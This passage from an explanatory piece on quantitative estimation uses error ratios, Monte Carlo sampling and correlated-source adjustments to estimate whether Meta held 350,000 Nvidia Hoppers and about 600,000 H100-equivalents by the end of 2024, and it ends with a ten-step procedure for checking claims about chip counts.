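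Multiplying the typical error by 1.645 gives a margin of about 41% for a 90% interval. Errors this large are better expressed as ratios, because an estimate can be twice the truth but can't be less than zero. The interval then runs from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5, or about 206,000–469,000 Hoppers.

Prices are the main source of error in the estimate, and a wider price range can outweigh all the other sources. An earlier Epoch AI calculation allowed $20,000–40,000 for an H100, so price alone could change the chip count by a factor of two. For 2024, Epoch AI now uses $25,000–32,000, which reduces that factor to about 1.3.

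### Monte Carlo sampling

The square-root rule doesn't cover the whole problem, because the starting stock has to be added and its error may be linked to the others. Monte Carlo sampling handles both. It replaces each uncertain input with a random value from its range, does the arithmetic, and repeats this thousands of times. Three draws might look like this:

| Output | Meta's share | Starting stock | Total | At least 350,000? |
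| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.45 million | 13.2% | 85,000 | 408,000 | Yes |
| 3.05 million | 8.9% | 70,000 | 341,000 | No |
| 2.70 million | 11.0% | 140,000 | 437,000 | Yes |

Values near the centre of each range should come up more often than values near the ends. When the totals from 10,000 draws are sorted from lowest to highest, the middle one is the best estimate, and the 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of the 90% interval. The fraction of totals that reach 350,000 is the probability that Meta met its target.

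If the inputs are all independent, the middle total is about 415,000, the interval is roughly 300,000–580,000, and 80% of draws reach the target.

But the inputs aren't all independent. If Epoch AI's prices are too high for both years, its chip counts are too low for both years. Meta's 11% share for 2023 is also the 2024 figure reused. A simulation can allow for this by making a high draw for the starting stock more likely when the draw for 2024 purchases is high. With a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched, the interval widens to about 280,000–610,000 and the probability falls to 76%.

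The calculation can't correct a badly chosen range. If Meta's true share was outside the range, using ten million draws instead of 10,000 would make the answer more precise but still wrong.

### Estimates that share a source

It's tempting to treat each row of the estimates table as a separate witness and average them all. If three independent estimates each have an error of 20%, their average has an error of only 11.5%. But if the estimates share a source, they also share its mistakes. For n estimates that each have error e and a correlation r with one another:

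error of the average = e × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

With a correlation of 0.8, the average of three has an error of 18.6%, barely better than one estimate alone.

The estimates for Meta share much of their evidence. Epoch AI's 11% is a rounded average of Bloomberg's and Omdia's figures, so it already includes Omdia's. Mora reports in *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia* that Omdia worked from companies' capital spending, server shipments and information from sellers. Comparing Omdia's count with Meta's capital spending therefore partly compares that spending with itself. The adjusted and unadjusted versions of each estimate aren't separate evidence either.

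Averaging the estimates is still a fair way to choose a central value, but it would be a mistake to narrow the interval because several of them agree. The error in Meta's share therefore stays at 20% here, even though three of the estimates are within about two percentage points of each other.

Meta's cluster sizes are more independent, because Meta knows them directly. Unfortunately they give only a minimum.

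### Did Meta reach 350,000?

Meta probably owned at least 350,000 Hoppers at the end of 2024. The best estimate is about 410,000, with a 90% interval of 280,000–610,000 and a 75% chance of at least 350,000. The true chance may be slightly higher, partly because of the November 2024 presentation. Buyers were also still waiting 8–11 months for H100s in late 2023, so Meta had probably already ordered many of the chips it was promising.

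The next table moves one input at a time across its 90% range and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Hoppers at the end of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's share of 2024 output | 8.3–16.0% | 320,000–530,000 |
| Nvidia's 2024 output | 2.1–3.5 million | 340,000–500,000 |
| Starting stock | 60,000–165,000 | 370,000–475,000 |

Meta's share affects the result most. With the other inputs at their central values, Meta misses the target if its share was below 9.3%. Omdia's published count implies 8.3% and the scaled-up count implies 10.1%, so finding out which months Omdia covered would do more to firm up the answer than further work on chip prices.

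The meaning of the claim matters even more than any of these inputs:

| Reading | Central estimate | Chance of at least 350,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100s and H200s owned | 410,000 | 75% |
| H100s only | 335,000 | 45% |
| H100s and H200s running | 310,000 | 30% |
| H100s and H200s bought during 2024 | 310,000 | 30% |

The second row assumes that a quarter of Meta's 2024 purchases were H200s. The share could be higher, because at least one analyst cited by Epoch AI expected H200s to make up most Hopper sales in the second half of the year. The third row assumes that a third of the year's purchases weren't yet in service. Meta (2024) said in its third-quarter results that its 2024 spending was "back-end weighted", so many chips probably arrived in the last few months of the year.

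Given the same evidence, one careful person could therefore conclude that Meta probably met its target, while another could conclude that it probably wasn't running 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

### The 600,000 equivalents

The second half of the claim requires about 250,000 H100-equivalents from other GPUs. Omdia estimated that Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips in 2024, as NZ Herald (2024) reported. The MI300X, the main model, has about 1.3 times the rated speed of an H100:

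173,000 × 1.3 ≈ 225,000 H100e

If Meta had exactly 350,000 Hoppers, it would have needed another 25,000 H100e, or about 80,000 A100s at 0.315 H100e each. That is about five times the 16,000 A100s in the research cluster Meta announced in 2022, though Meta surely had other A100s. With 410,000 Hoppers, it would have had 635,000 H100e without counting any A100s.

The AMD figure is the least reliable part of the estimate. Epoch AI considers Omdia's estimate of Meta's share of AMD's sales to be high. If Meta bought only 100,000 MI300s, the central estimate of the total drops to 540,000, not counting A100s. The chance that Meta had "almost 600,000" is perhaps 60%. Counting Meta's own MTIA chips would make it more likely that Meta reached that number, since Omdia estimated that it deployed about 1.5 million of them, but that would test a different promise from the one Zuckerberg made.

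### The procedure

1. Find the original wording and ignore the repeats.
2. Rewrite the claim as one sentence with a chip model, a quantity and a date. Say whether the company owns, rents or runs the chips.
3. Estimate what the company had at the start of the period, and subtract it to find how many chips it needed to buy.
4. Divide that by the maker's output of the same chips over the same months, to find the share the company needed.
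5. Compare this with the share that revenue figures and analysts' counts suggest.
6. Use spending, power and buildings to set a maximum, and the company's own disclosures to set a minimum.
7. Group estimates that share a source, and don't narrow the range because they agree.
8. Give each input a range and combine them by sampling, with linked inputs moving together.
9. State a best estimate, a 90% interval and the probability that the claim is true.
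10. Change one input at a time, then the reading, to see what would reverse the answer.
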